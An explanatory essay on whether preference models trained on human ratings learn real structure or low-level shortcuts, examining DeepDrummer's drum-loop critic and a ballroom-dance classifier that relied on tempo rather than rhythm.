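# What models trained on human ratings respond to: structure or low-level features

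## Preference models, structure and shortcuts

A preference model is a machine-learning model that predicts how much people will like something, such as a drum loop, a piano piece or a chatbot's answer. Developers train it on people's likes and dislikes, marks out of five, or choices between two items. The trained model can score items that nobody has rated. Some developers use the scores to filter a generator's output. Others train the generator itself to produce items that score highly, and a preference model used this way is called a reward model. Companies routinely use reward models to train chatbots.

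People usually like a thing for several reasons at once, which makes it hard to know what a preference model has learned. Suppose a listener dislikes drum loops with clumsy rhythms, and those loops also happen to contain harsh, high-pitched sounds. A model that had learned only to mark down harsh sounds would predict that listener's ratings quite well. *DeepDrummer* (Alain, Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues, 2020) raised this doubt about its own drum-loop generator, whose preference model, called the critic, learns one user's taste from likes and dislikes. The critic might have learned something about rhythm, or only how to screen out unpleasant noises.

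### How a preference model learns from ratings

With like/dislike labels, the model takes an item x and outputs a number f(x) between 0 and 1. The usual training loss is cross-entropy, which is −log f(x) if the user liked the item and −log(1 − f(x)) if not. A confident wrong prediction increases the loss far more than a hesitant one. Training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the average loss. The expected loss is lowest when f(x) equals the probability that the user likes x, so Alain and colleagues can interpret their critic's output as the chance of a like.

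When the ratings are numerical scores, the task is regression, and the loss is usually the squared difference between the predicted and actual scores. The best possible predictor under this loss gives the average score of all items that share the same features. *Genre Bias or Aesthetic Perception?* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a study of models that rate songs, writes this average as E[y | z], where y is a song's rating and z is its features.

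With pairs, most developers use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952. It assumes that each item has a hidden positive strength, and that a judge picks item A over item B with probability p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)). The RLHF Book, an online textbook on training language models with human feedback, shows the step that makes this usable for a neural network. Write each strength as e raised to a score s, which may be any number, and the formula becomes

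P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(s(A) − s(B)), where sigmoid(d) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)).

The loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the formula gave to the listener's actual choice. If a model scores loop A at 1.2 and loop B at 0.4, the difference is 0.8 and sigmoid(0.8) is about 0.69, so the model predicts a 69% chance that the listener picks A. If the listener picks A, the loss is 0.37 and the training step moves the two scores a little further apart. If the listener picks B, the loss is 1.17 and the step moves the scores closer together, with a gradient more than twice as large (0.69 against 0.31).

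Scores of 11.2 and 10.4 would have produced the same numbers, because the formula uses only the difference between them. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) points out that for chatbots, the arbitrary constant added to the scores can vary from one prompt to the next, so a 3 on one prompt and a 2 on another do not show which answer is better. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, therefore warns against reading a raw score as an absolute measure of worth. The common measure of performance is pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs in which the model gives the higher score to the item people preferred, which is 50% for guessing.

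Developers can turn scores into pairs, but it is unclear whether they gain much by doing so. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) compared regression with Bradley–Terry training for language reward models. The best version of each scored about the same on a standard benchmark (92.7 and 93.0), though a model trained with one and then the other reached 93.7. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) finds the wider evidence inconsistent. Pairs helped in some work on mathematical reasoning and speech quality, but neither approach was reliably better on Atari games. Pairs can also be hard to collect for music. Alain and colleagues dropped an early pairwise version of their interface because users tended to forget the first clip by the time they had heard the second.

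All of these losses favour any feature that helps predict the label, and none includes a term for the rater's reasons. If raters mostly choose the longer answer, for example, the model learns to give weight to length. These shared properties matter more than the choice of loss for whether a model responds to rhythm or to harshness.

### Spectrum, MFCCs and rhythm

A digital recording is a list of numbers that describe the sound wave, 44,100 per second in DeepDrummer's loops. To find out which frequencies are present, software cuts the recording into short slices called frames, typically a few hundredths of a second long, and computes each frame's spectrum, which is how much energy it has at each frequency. A kick drum has most of its energy at low frequencies and a hi-hat at high ones. People generally hear a sound as brighter when the centre of its spectrum is higher.

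Mel-frequency cepstral coefficients (MFCCs) summarize a spectrum in a short list of numbers. The software adds up the energy in a set of frequency bands, which are narrow at low frequencies and wide at high ones to approximate human hearing, and takes the logarithm of each total. It then describes the resulting curve as a sum of smooth waves and keeps the first few. These capture the broad shape of the spectrum, such as whether it tilts towards the bass or the treble, but not the fine detail.

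Rhythm depends on when the hits fall, so it can be detected only across a sequence of frames. The MFCCs jump whenever a drum sounds, and the gaps between the jumps give the timing. Averaging the frames over the whole loop destroys this information, because an average does not depend on order. For example, consider two sixteen-step bars, one with short kicks on steps 1, 5, 9 and 13, and the other with the same four kicks on steps 1 to 4. The first is a steady dance beat and the second is a brief burst followed by silence, but if the hits are too short to overlap, the two bars have almost the same average MFCCs. A model that receives only the averages cannot respond to the difference, however it is trained. DeepDrummer's critic receives the frames in order, so it is able to respond to the difference, but that does not establish that it does.

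Music researchers have long criticized order-free methods. *Identifying Cover Songs Using Information-Theoretic Measures of Similarity* (2014) notes that they cannot model rhythm, harmony or melody, which are sequences with repetition and variation. Widmer (2016) argues in *Getting Closer to the Essence of Music* that frames are the wrong level of description even when a model keeps their order, because listeners hear events such as notes and chords. Beethoven's piano sonata *Les Adieux* opens with three chords. The third is a surprise, and most pianists play it slightly late to heighten the effect, but a listener can perceive the delay only by hearing the chords as separate events.

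Widmer also reports that adding time to models built on MFCCs had brought mixed results. In one study, the time-aware model fitted the data better but was no better at recognising genre. Widmer calls the essay a personal manifesto, and a neural network can in principle assemble events from frames by itself. Still, the essay gives a good reason not to assume that a model has learned rhythm just because rhythm was in its input.

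A low-level feature is a property that simple statistics can capture, such as the average spectrum or loudness of a sound, or the word count of a text. Structure is how the parts are arranged, such as the timing of hits in music or the order of steps in an argument. The distinction is not always sharp. For example, the number of hits in a bar is related to rhythm, but a model could use this count while ignoring where the hits fall.

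### What counts as a shortcut

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard tests but fail under more demanding conditions. In one example, a small network was trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network easily classified new pictures that followed this pattern, but it did no better than guessing when position no longer indicated the shape, because it had learned the positions and nothing useful about the shapes. The paper also cites a real classifier that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, partly from a metal token visible on the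 scan, which helped it predict pneumonia because rates of the disease differed between hospitals.

Zhang and colleagues formally define a shortcut in rating data. They split an item's features into the relevant quality q, some other feature g, and a remainder. Ideally, the rating y depends on q alone, so that p(y | q, g) = p(y | q). A shortcut exists if, in the training data, the rating still depends on g after q is fixed. They measure this dependence with the conditional mutual information I(y; g | q), which is zero when g adds no information about the rating beyond q, and positive otherwise.

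Training exploits such a dependence because doing so lowers the loss. Suppose that among loops with equally good rhythms, half sound dull and get an average rating of 3.5, while the other half sound bright and get 2.5. A regression model that predicted 3 for all of them would have an extra squared error of 0.25 per loop. Using brightness removes that error, so the model with the lowest loss uses it.

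The definition does not cover every case. In the stars-and-moons pictures the measure is zero, because shape already determines the label and position adds nothing, yet the network relied on position. When g merely accompanies q, the data do not favour either, and the outcome depends on which is easier for the network to learn. Geirhos and colleagues point out that ordinary training favours simple functions, and that cross-entropy drives little further learning once a simple predictor works. A preference model may therefore pick up a shortcut because the ratings depend on g, or because g is easier to extract than q.

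Someone also has to decide what q includes. If the listener was judging the sound of the drums as well as the rhythm, then brightness is part of q and a model should use it. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, shows that we cannot decide this from statistics alone. In a set of reviews, both "pizza" and "amazing" may correlate with positive verdicts. Under one definition, both correlations are spurious because no single word should predict the verdict. Under another, a correlation is spurious if changing the word would not change the verdict, so only the correlation with "pizza" is spurious.

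The two definitions also conflict in the other direction. If a dataset has the right balance of "was" and "wasn't", and of "delicious" and "disappointing", no single word predicts the verdict, even though swapping any one of them reverses it. Rhythm plausibly works the same way. A snare on step 7 may be good or bad depending on the hits around it, so each hit's correlation with the ratings could be close to zero even for a listener who cares only about rhythm.

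Eisenstein concludes that defining a spurious feature requires knowledge of the subject. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) adds that many features researchers call spurious help determine the right label, so a model that ignored them completely would be wrong. By contrast, *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) counts response length and stylistic bias among the factors that don't influence the true reward, and tries to build a reward model whose score doesn't react to them. That seems right when the extra length is padding, but less obviously right when the longer answer includes a step that the shorter one left out.

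### Why held-out accuracy cannot reveal a shortcut

Developers normally check a model on held-out data, a random portion of the ratings kept back from training. This catches a model that has only memorised its examples, but it does not catch a shortcut, because a random split leaves the same shortcut in both portions. If harsh sounds and bad rhythms go together in the training loops, they also go together in the held-out loops. If brightness alone agrees with the listener's verdict on 80% of loops, a model that uses only brightness will score about 80% on both portions.

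At least three rules pass a held-out test on the stars-and-moons pictures: judging by shape, judging by position, and counting white pixels, which works because the moons are smaller. Geirhos and colleagues note that such a test cannot distinguish these rules, and that a test set with randomised sizes would rule out the pixel count. Collecting more data of the same kind does not help much.

Eisenstein and colleagues measured how much reward models with similar accuracy can differ in their choices. They trained five copies of T5, a Google language model, from scratch with different random seeds, then fine-tuned each copy five times on the same human preferences, which gave 25 reward models for each task and model size. On summaries of Reddit posts, the medium-sized models had a mean held-out accuracy of 69.3%, with a standard deviation of only 0.7 points. Yet when two models from different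 copies each picked the best of 16 candidate summaries, they chose different ones more than half the time. This shows that models with practically the same accuracy can have learned noticeably different rules, although some of the disagreements must have been between summaries of nearly equal merit, and the result does not show that any model relied on a shortcut.

### Raters, labels and models

Discussions of this subject often run together three questions: what the raters respond to, what information their labels carry, and what the model computes.

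The first question is about people, and an experimenter can answer it by playing them the same loop with a different rhythm. The answer to the second also depends on what the raters happened to hear. A listener may care about syncopation, but if every loop in the session was equally syncopated, the ratings can't show it. *What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) makes this distinction for language data, between the preferences a dataset can measure and those its raters express. It compares two datasets, PRISM and Community Alignment, whose raters were all told to start conversations about values. PRISM's answers came from 21 language models and differ mostly in style, tone and whether the model engages with the topic at all. In Community Alignment, a single model wrote four answers with diverse values, which differ in content, so the same person's ratings would have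 given different information in each dataset.

A preference model may use only part of the information in the labels, and it may also use features the raters never cared about. Movva and colleagues note that a model can learn a feature even if it did not cause the preference.

A critic's scores might not depend on rhythm because its listener ignored rhythm, because the loops hardly varied in rhythm, or because brightness was easier to learn. In the first case the critic is faithful to its listener, even if the result is unmusical. Only in the last case did it miss something it could have learned from its data. In all three cases, the score could stay the same when someone scrambles the rhythm, so testing the model shows little about its faithfulness unless people have judged the same altered loops.

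The opposite mistake is to see good predictions and assume a human-like method. Geirhos and colleagues tell of rats that seemed to find their way through a maze by fine differences in colour, until the researchers discovered that the rats were smelling the paint. Researchers have several ways of looking for the equivalent in a preference model:

- A best-and-worst comparison examines the items that the model scores highest and lowest and infers from them what it responds to.
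- A perturbation test changes one property of an item and measures how the score moves, and *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) distinguishes changes that ought to make no difference from minimal changes that ought to reverse the verdict.
- Input ablation removes part of the input, with or without retraining the model, and measures how much accuracy remains.
- A simple baseline uses low-level features alone, to see how close it comes to the full model.
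- A rebalanced test set contains items in which the suspected shortcut no longer goes with quality.
- An optimisation test pushes a generator towards ever higher scores and checks whether people still like what comes out.
- A sparse autoencoder, a second network trained on the model's internal activity, rewrites that activity as a few active features at a time, many of which people can name.

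## DeepDrummer: a critic of drum loops trained on eighty ratings

DeepDrummer is a research prototype from Mila, an artificial intelligence institute in Quebec. Alain and colleagues built it to help people explore musical ideas quickly. Its critic trains on each like or dislike before the system chooses the next loop. In a shorter conference version of the paper, they explain that they wanted a useful filter rather than a perfect model of someone's taste. A critic that only filtered out awful noises might therefore count as a success. Whether it also learned anything about rhythm depends a good deal on how the system makes and chooses its loops.

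### How the generator makes a loop

The generator randomly fills cells in a grid of 16 time steps and four tracks. For each track, it picks one of 340 recorded drum sounds, which plays at every filled cell in that track. The 16 steps make one bar at 120 beats per minute, so a loop lasts two seconds and each step lasts an eighth of a second. Software then mixes the tracks into a single-channel recording.

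The generator has no parameters to train and almost no built-in assumptions about music, so any musical sense in the results has to come from the critic. The grid alone allows 2^64 patterns (about 1.8 × 10^19), and the choice of sounds brings the total to roughly 10^28 different loops, most of which are presumably a mess.

Alain and colleagues deliberately put a few unpleasant sounds in the library. They did not sort the sounds into kicks, snares and hi-hats, or assign roles to particular sounds. This lets users add sounds just by copying files into a folder, and it can lead to creative uses of odd sounds. It also makes the generator as likely to play a harsh noise on every beat as a kick drum.

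### The critic's input and training

The critic receives only the finished audio, not the grid. Software converts the recording to MFCCs, which form a table with time along one side and the coefficients along the other. Four convolutional layers, with 64, 64, 64 and 8 filters, process this table. Each layer slides its filters over its input and records how well each patch of 4 by 8 cells matches each filter, so it can detect the same sound wherever it occurs. A layer of 128 units then combines the results from the whole loop, and the critic outputs probabilities of like and dislike that add up to 1.

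The network has about 291,000 parameters. Alain and colleagues kept it small because small networks are easier to train on little data. To guard against memorising the examples, they used the standard techniques of dropout, which switches off random units during training, and weight decay, which pulls the parameters towards zero. Every user gets a new critic with random starting parameters, so it doesn't learn from other people's ratings. Each newly rated loop joins the training set, and the critic keeps training throughout the session with the cross-entropy loss.

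Eighty ratings give the critic little to learn from, since each like or dislike carries at most one bit of information. The critic also can't learn the library sound by sound. Eighty loops have 320 places for a sound, so if the system picked uniformly at random from the library, the average sound would appear about once and roughly four in ten would never appear. To predict anything about a loop made from unfamiliar sounds, the critic has to generalise from their acoustic properties. MFCCs make this fairly easy for harshness, because they capture it in any frame where a harsh sound is playing. A preference about rhythm is harder to learn, because the critic must work out which arrangements of hits matter while the sounds change from loop to loop. It could still learn about rhythm from 80 ratings, but it would probably learn about harshness first.

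The way DeepDrummer collects its ratings could still help the critic learn about rhythm. If the critic quickly learns to avoid harsh sounds, later loops will contain fewer of them, and the ratings of those loops will depend more on other qualities.

### Searching for loops with high scores

The critic can only score a loop that already exists, and nobody could score 10^28 of them. DeepDrummer therefore searches with the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a standard statistical method for drawing random items so that each comes up in proportion to some score. Here the score is the critic's output, so a loop x should come up with probability p(x) proportional to f(x). The search goes as follows:

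1. Start from a random loop x, render it to audio and compute f(x).
2. Propose another loop x', render it and compute f(x').
3. Compute the acceptance ratio, f(x')/f(x).
4. If the ratio is 1 or more, move to x'. If it is less than 1, move to x' with a probability equal to the ratio, and otherwise stay at x.
5. Repeat from step 2 many times, then use the loop that the search has reached.

Suppose the current loop scores 0.6. If the proposed loop scores 0.9, the search always moves to it. If the proposed loop scores 0.3, the ratio of the new score to the current one is 0.5, so the search moves to it half the time. Occasional moves to lower-scoring loops keep the search from getting stuck and give the user some variety.

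The search visits loops in proportion to their scores. Suppose loop A scores 0.6, loop B scores 0.3, and the search is as likely to propose B from A as A from B. It accepts every proposed move from B to A but only half of those from A to B. The moves in the two directions balance when the search spends twice as long at A as at B, which matches the ratio of their scores. Turning scores into probabilities requires dividing by the sum of f over all possible loops, but this sum cancels in the ratio, so the search never has to compute it.

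Sampling in proportion to the score is a rather weak filter. If one loop in a hundred scored 0.9 and the rest scored 0.1, this sampling would raise the share of high-scoring loops from 1% to only about 8%. For the evaluation, Alain and colleagues wanted to play people the best loops the system could find, so they used only loops that scored at least 0.95.

### The trial

In the first phase, each of the 25 participants rated 80 loops, which the system drew in proportion to the latest critic's scores. DeepDrummer therefore mostly plays loops that its critic predicts the person will like, whereas many active-learning systems choose borderline cases. As a result, the most useful ratings come when the person dislikes a loop that the critic scored highly.

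In the second phase, the critic stopped learning and each person rated 60 new loops. Half came from a search with the trained critic, and half from a search with the untrained critic, which still had its random starting parameters. The system mixed the two kinds in random order and did not tell people which was which. This is a good design because ten minutes of rating drum loops may change people's taste or wear out their patience, and comparing early ratings with late ones would have confused those changes with the critic's progress.

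People liked 37% of the untrained critic's loops and about 54% of the trained critic's. Eighteen of the 25 people (72%) liked more of the trained critic's loops, and the other seven liked the same number or fewer. For nine people (36%), the increase was at least 20 percentage points, or six loops out of 30. Alain and colleagues applied a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the individual changes by size and compares the rises with the falls, and got a p-value of 0.00013, so chance alone would be very unlikely to produce such a rise.

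The results for individuals are noisier, because each person gave only 30 ratings of each kind. If the critics had learned nothing, the difference between the two liking rates would still vary from person to person with a standard deviation of about 0.13, and around two people in 25 would gain 0.2 or more by luck. Nine did, which suggests that most of the large gains were real.

In the trial, the critics also overestimated how often users would like the loops they scored highly. A critic's output is supposed to be the probability of a like, so people should have liked at least 95% of the loops that scored 0.95 or higher, but they liked 54%. A critic trained on only eighty examples can easily be wrong, and a search for very high scores tends to find the loops that it overrates.

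The 37% baseline also calls for some caution, because it may be unusually low. An untrained network has no information about the user, but it still scores some loops higher than others, and its loops had to meet the 0.95 threshold too. Loops that push a random network to an extreme output might be unusual, for example very loud or very dense. Using 25 different random networks would cancel out some of these quirks, but perhaps not all. A third set of loops, taken straight from the generator, would have shown whether a low baseline accounts for part of the 17-point rise.

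People could click before a loop finished playing, which may have led them to judge the sound more than the rhythm. Rejecting a screech takes about a second, but deciding whether a pattern works as a groove takes longer. Each two-second loop played four times so that people could judge the rhythm, with another second for the last sounds to fade. Eighty full playbacks would take 12 minutes and the plan allowed ten for the first phase, so if the sessions ran to schedule, people must have cut quite a few loops short.

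### The rhythm question and the answer to it

To try to address their own doubt about rhythm and noise, Alain and colleagues combined the critics into an ensemble and used it to rank all 3,500 loops from the trial, 140 for each of the 25 people. They then compared the top five loops with the bottom five.

The worst five loops were busy, and all contained high-frequency noises. The best five had a clear rhythm and used conventional drum sounds. Alain and colleagues consider this partial evidence that the critics had learned something about rhythm.

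The paper's main text describes this comparison as using the ensemble to produce the best and worst loops, but the appendix describes a ranking of loops that already existed. The difference matters because a search for new loops could have considered far more loops and found ones with much more extreme scores, including strange loops that the critics had badly misjudged. A ranking can find only loops from the 25 sessions. The main text also omits that all the worst loops had high-frequency noises, so someone who read only that part would think the evidence for rhythm was stronger than it is.

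### Whether the comparison isolates rhythm

The best and worst loops differ in both sound and rhythm. Alain and colleagues found clear rhythms and conventional sounds together in the best loops. We would expect clear rhythms there if the critics responded only to rhythm, and conventional sounds if they responded only to harshness, so we cannot tell from the ten clips which property affected the scores.

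The five lowest-scoring loops give DeepDrummer some support, because they had busy patterns as well as bad sounds. The generator draws the pattern and the sounds separately, so in its raw output a harsh sound is as likely to come with a simple pattern as with a cluttered one. If the critic had only learned to recognise bad sounds, loops with bad sounds and ordinary patterns should have been at the bottom too. The scores therefore probably depended on the pattern in some way.

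That dependence may simply be on the number of hits, a low-level feature. This number also affects the average spectrum. A harsh sound played twelve times in a loop contributes about four times as much high-frequency energy as the same sound played three times, a difference of 6 decibels. A critic that responded only to the total amount of harsh sound, and not to its timing, would therefore tend to rank busy, noisy loops lowest.

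Even a weak link would produce this effect at the extremes. Suppose that total harshness and busyness both follow a bell curve across the 3,500 loops, that their correlation is 0.3, and that the critic scores harshness alone. The five harshest loops would be about 3.2 standard deviations harsher than average and about one standard deviation busier, even though busyness had no effect on the score.

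The clear rhythm of the best five is harder to explain away, and I expect most defenders of the rhythm interpretation to cite it.

But this too may depend on the sounds. A listener easily hears the beat when a kick and a snare mark it, but the same grid played on four long, hissing noises may seem to have no rhythm. The descriptions are also informal and cover only five clips on each side. Someone who already knows which loops ranked highest can easily hear more order in them than a listener who doesn't.

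Another concern is that some critics in the ensemble had trained on loops they were ranking, but this probably had little effect. Of the 3,500 loops, 2,000 came from the training phase, and each of those was in only one critic's training set. If the ensemble gives its 25 members equal weight, one critic's training on a loop can shift the average score by at most 0.04. That could change which loops make the top five if many scores are close, but it could hardly lift a poor loop into that group.

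Averaging also hides individual taste. If one person likes steady beats and another likes syncopation, the rhythm preferences their critics learned will partly cancel, while a dislike of screeching that nearly everyone shares will remain. The ensemble may make the critics look more alike, and more sensitive to noise, than they were individually. The comparison could also understate what some of them had learned about rhythm.

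Looking only at examples with the most extreme scores can hide a feature that a network has encoded. In *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations*, O'Mahony, Nikolov and O'Sullivan (2024) trained a small network to tell squares, ovals and hearts apart. In about 60% of the training pictures, position indicated the shape, with squares on the left. The network's internal activity showed that it had encoded position to some extent, but the six pictures with the highest scores for "square" were all large squares, with no apparent preference for the left. The link with position was easier to see in six pictures from the middle of the ranking, of which three were other shapes on the left, one was a square on the left, and two were squares elsewhere.

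Six pictures are no better a sample than five drum loops, but the same reasoning applies. Items at the top of a ranking tend to combine the features that raise the score, while items in the middle often have some but not others. The most informative loops for DeepDrummer would have a clear rhythm and harsh sounds, or a muddled rhythm and pleasant sounds. Critics that responded to both rhythm and sound should score these loops near the middle, while critics that responded only to sound should score the pleasant ones high and the harsh ones low. The ten clips from the top and bottom of the ranking include neither kind.

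*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a review of research on how neural networks work internally, treats high-scoring examples as a source of hypotheses that still need validation, because the features these examples share may not cause their scores. A longer list of examples does not remove this problem, even when researchers can rank every item, as they have done with single words in language reward models.

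### Whether the rise in liking shows more

The improvement from 37% to 54% is much stronger evidence than the ten clips, but it addresses a different question. It shows that the critics learned something that helped them choose new loops, though avoiding bad sounds could account for the whole improvement.

Suppose a listener can't stand 31 of the 340 sounds, likes 54% of the loops that contain none of them, and dislikes every other loop. If each loop uses four sounds drawn at random, about 68% of loops avoid all 31, so the listener would like about 37% of unfiltered loops (0.68 × 0.54). A critic that ignored rhythm and only removed the loops containing a hated sound would raise that figure to 54%.

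These numbers are only an illustration. Alain and colleagues planted a few unpleasant sounds, not thirty-one, though a listener might well dislike some of the ordinary ones too. Few people would reject every loop that contains a bad sound. An equally simple calculation could produce the same rise from rhythm, so the liking rates fit either account.

A more recent experiment shows the same gap with raters whose rules are known to the researchers. Hidaka, Imasato and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Value Criteria from Ordinal Preferences*, had a language model write short pieces of music for 16 simulated raters, each with a rule hidden from the model, such as a target tempo or a rising melody. In each of 20 rounds, the rater ranked three new pieces and the best one so far, and the model used the rankings to guess what to write next. Over 480 runs, scores rose on average by 52% of the difference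 between the starting piece's score and a perfect score.

Yet the model had often not worked out the rule. Hidaka and colleagues gave it the histories and descriptions from the earlier runs and asked which of two unfamiliar pieces a rater would prefer. Its accuracy stayed near chance, and success in the earlier runs did not predict success on this test. In one run with a rule that rewarded rising melodies, the model found a rising line by chance, kept it, and reached a perfect score, although its written descriptions of the rater's taste never mentioned rising melodies. Much of the improvement did not require feedback. When the model wrote 60 varied pieces without any, the best of them closed 62% of the gap on average.

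DeepDrummer differs in that it trains a critic for each user, its raters were real people, and it beat its own untrained baseline on loops that nobody had heard before. The critics must have learned some feature that carries over to new loops, which the language model didn't need to do to keep a melody it had found by luck. But the experiment by Hidaka and colleagues is a good reason not to infer from the improvement what rule the critics learned.

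The trial is strong evidence that 80 ratings were enough to improve DeepDrummer's suggestions for most people. The ranking is weaker evidence that the critics gave conventional sounds higher scores and that their scores depended on the pattern, perhaps only on how many hits it contained. The ranking also makes it somewhat more plausible that the critics were sensitive to the timing of the hits, but a critic insensitive to timing could have produced the same ten clips.

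### The released data

Alain and colleagues released the code and all 3,500 loops with their ratings, but nobody seems to have published a later analysis of the ratings. Hung, Chen and colleagues (2021) compared several drum-loop generators in *A Benchmarking Initiative for Audio-Domain Music Generation Using the Freesound Loop Dataset*. They mention DeepDrummer in one sentence, as a system that uses human feedback to produce patterns a user likes, and do not reanalyse its data. As of March 2025, Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, listed only four copies of the code by other users and dated the last change to August 2020, the month the paper came out.

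The released ratings could be used to check how well a loop's average spectrum and number of hits predict the likes without any information about timing. They cannot show why a person disliked a particular loop. In an appendix, Alain and colleagues raise the possibility of asking users why, and even a choice between "sound" and "rhythm" would have helped to separate the two in the labels. To separate them in the critic's scores, someone would have to change a loop's rhythm while keeping its sounds the same, and vice versa.

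## A dance-music classifier that depended on exact tempo

Researchers building music classifiers faced a version of DeepDrummer's problem years earlier, with labels such as "tango" or "reggae" instead of ratings. Bob Sturm, who studies machine listening, has spent more than a decade testing whether accurate classifiers recognise the musical qualities their labels refer to.

Sturm (2016), in *The "Horse" Inside*, uses the word "horse" for a system that appears to solve a problem but doesn't. The name comes from Clever Hans, a real horse that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping out answers with a hoof. Hans had learned to respond to involuntary cues from his questioners. Sturm and Flexer explain in *Validity in Music Information Research Experiments* (2023) that giving Hans more sums would not have exposed this. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found the cause by keeping the questions the same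 and changing how people asked them.

### From a recording to a dance label

Sturm's main example is DeSPerF-BALLROOM, a neural network that identifies which dance a recording is for. Sturm built it with a method by Aggelos Pikrakis that had won a 2013 contest in labelling Latin music, and trained it on recordings from BALLROOM, a public dataset of 698 half-minute excerpts from a ballroom-dancing website. The dataset's creators wanted systems to learn "repetitive rhythmic patterns" from it. The seven labels were cha-cha, jive, quickstep, rumba, samba, tango and waltz, which included Viennese waltz.

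Pikrakis hoped that the system's input features would capture tempo, metre and rhythm. The system handles a recording as follows:

1. Cut it into overlapping ten-second segments, with a new one starting every second.
2. Compute 13 MFCCs every 5 milliseconds, each time from a frame that lasts 100 milliseconds.
3. Compare the sequence of MFCCs with a copy of itself shifted by 5 milliseconds, then 10, and so on up to 4 seconds.
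4. Convert the resulting 800 distances into numbers between 0 and 1 that are high at the shifts where the sound repeats.
5. Pass these numbers to a network with about 2.2 million parameters, which gives each label a probability, and let the segments vote on the final label.

If m(i) is the list of MFCCs for frame i, the distance in step 3 for a shift of l frames is

d(l) = √( Σ ‖m(i) − m(i + l)‖² ) / n,

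where the sum covers the n pairs of frames that overlap after the shift. When the music repeats every l frames, m(i) and m(i + l) are similar and the distance is small. In one waltz at about 180 beats per minute (BPM), the features peak every third of a second, which is one beat, and the highest peaks are a second apart, which is one bar.

The distance measures how much the sound changed but not which frequencies changed, so the system has almost no information about instruments or melody. It can't penalize harsh sounds, as DeepDrummer's critic may have done. Whatever it learned has to do with timing, so rhythm seems the obvious explanation for its accuracy.

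However, Sturm estimates that the features capture a pattern only if it repeats at least twice within four seconds. In 4/4 time, a one-bar pattern does this only above 120 BPM, and a two-bar pattern only above 240 BPM. Many of the cha-chas have a two-bar pattern, but cha-chas are normally played at about half that tempo.

Sturm trained the system on 492 recordings and tested it on the other 206. It got 190 right, or 92%, compared with about one in seven for guessing.

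### Why tempo almost gives the label away

The website sold music for dance competitions, and the World DanceSport Federation sets a narrow range of tempos for each dance. Most of the recordings fall in or near these ranges, although several break the rules. A system could therefore identify many of the dances by measuring the tempo.

Sturm tried this with a simple classifier that finds the training recording with the nearest tempo and copies its label. It did far better than guessing but mixed up dances with similar tempos, such as cha-cha and tango. Sturm then halved or doubled the tempos of some dances, and the same classifier became about as accurate as DeSPerF-BALLROOM. Applying these factors to the official ranges shows why it worked:

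| Dance | Official tempo (BPM) | Factor | Adjusted tempo (BPM) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samba | 100–104 | 0.5 | 50–52 |
| Jive | 168–176 | 0.5 | 84–88 |
| Quickstep | 200–208 | 0.5 | 100–104 |
| Tango | 124–132 | 1 | 124–132 |
| Waltz | 84–90 | 2 | 168–180 |
| Viennese waltz | 174–180 | 1 | 174–180 |
| Rumba | 100–108 | 2 | 200–216 |
| Cha-cha | 120–128 | 2 | 240–256 |

After the adjustment, the only tempo ranges that overlap are those of the two waltzes, which share a label. But this comparison overstates how well tempo separates the dances, because the adjustment factor is chosen using the correct label. A real system would need another cue to decide whether to halve or double the tempo, and Sturm suspected that DeSPerF-BALLROOM had learned one.

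Systems can also predict the labels from features that have even less to do with rhythm. The bandoneon, a kind of accordion, appears only in the tangos, so a different system could recognise them by its sound. Sturm also reduced each segment's 800 numbers to their mean, their variance and how often they crossed 0.5, and a simple classifier still got over 70% right. *Randomly weighted CNNs for (music) audio classification* (2018) reports an average accuracy of 89.82% on a larger collection from the same website, using features from an untrained network and training only the classifier that used those features.

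### Stretching the recordings

Software can slow down or speed up a recording without changing its pitch. This changes the tempo but keeps the rhythm, because the gaps between notes grow or shrink in the same proportion. *On Evaluation Validity in Music Autotagging* (2014) uses the term "irrelevant transformation" for a change that should not affect the right answer. Researchers have since tried tempo and pitch changes on preference models too.

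Sturm took each test recording that DeSPerF-BALLROOM had labelled correctly and changed its speed in steps of 1% until the label became wrong. Changes of at most 6% reduced the system's accuracy to the level of guessing. Changes just as small corrected all 16 original errors. Shifting the pitch by up to 16% made little difference. The system mislabelled a dozen cha-chas, most of them as tangos, when they were sped up by an average of only 3.7 BPM.

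This procedure uses the most damaging small change to each recording, so it overstates the harm from an arbitrary 5% change. Sturm also made 32 versions of every test recording, at speeds ranging from 15% slower to 15% faster, and counted the results for all of them. The system mislabelled most versions of every dance except the waltz. It correctly labelled 66% of the waltz versions and about 47% of the cha-cha versions.

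The errors depended closely on the tempo. When Sturm set the tempo between 129 and 130.5 BPM, the system labelled every cha-cha, jive and tango in the test set as a tango. Between 95 and 96.5 BPM, it labelled every cha-cha, rumba and tango as a rumba. At other tempos, it labelled all the cha-chas as sambas or waltzes.

The problem also occurs in models much simpler than deep networks. Sturm and Flexer trained seven such models on the same dataset, this time with eight labels, and described each recording with only 13 numbers about timing. The models labelled between 66% and 72% of recordings correctly. When they changed the speed of every test recording by the same amount, accuracy again depended on the tempo. Sturm and Flexer conclude that, at best, the models rely on both tempo and rhythm.

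### Noise bursts and random drum patterns

Sturm made 200 recordings that differed only in speed. Each repeated a short burst of noise at a steady rate, between 50 and 260 bursts per minute. Although they all had the same trivial rhythm, the system confidently gave them different labels depending on the rate. The rates it labelled jive, quickstep and tango matched the tempos of those dances in the training data. The rates it labelled cha-cha and rumba were double the training tempos, and those it labelled samba were half, similar to the factors in the table.

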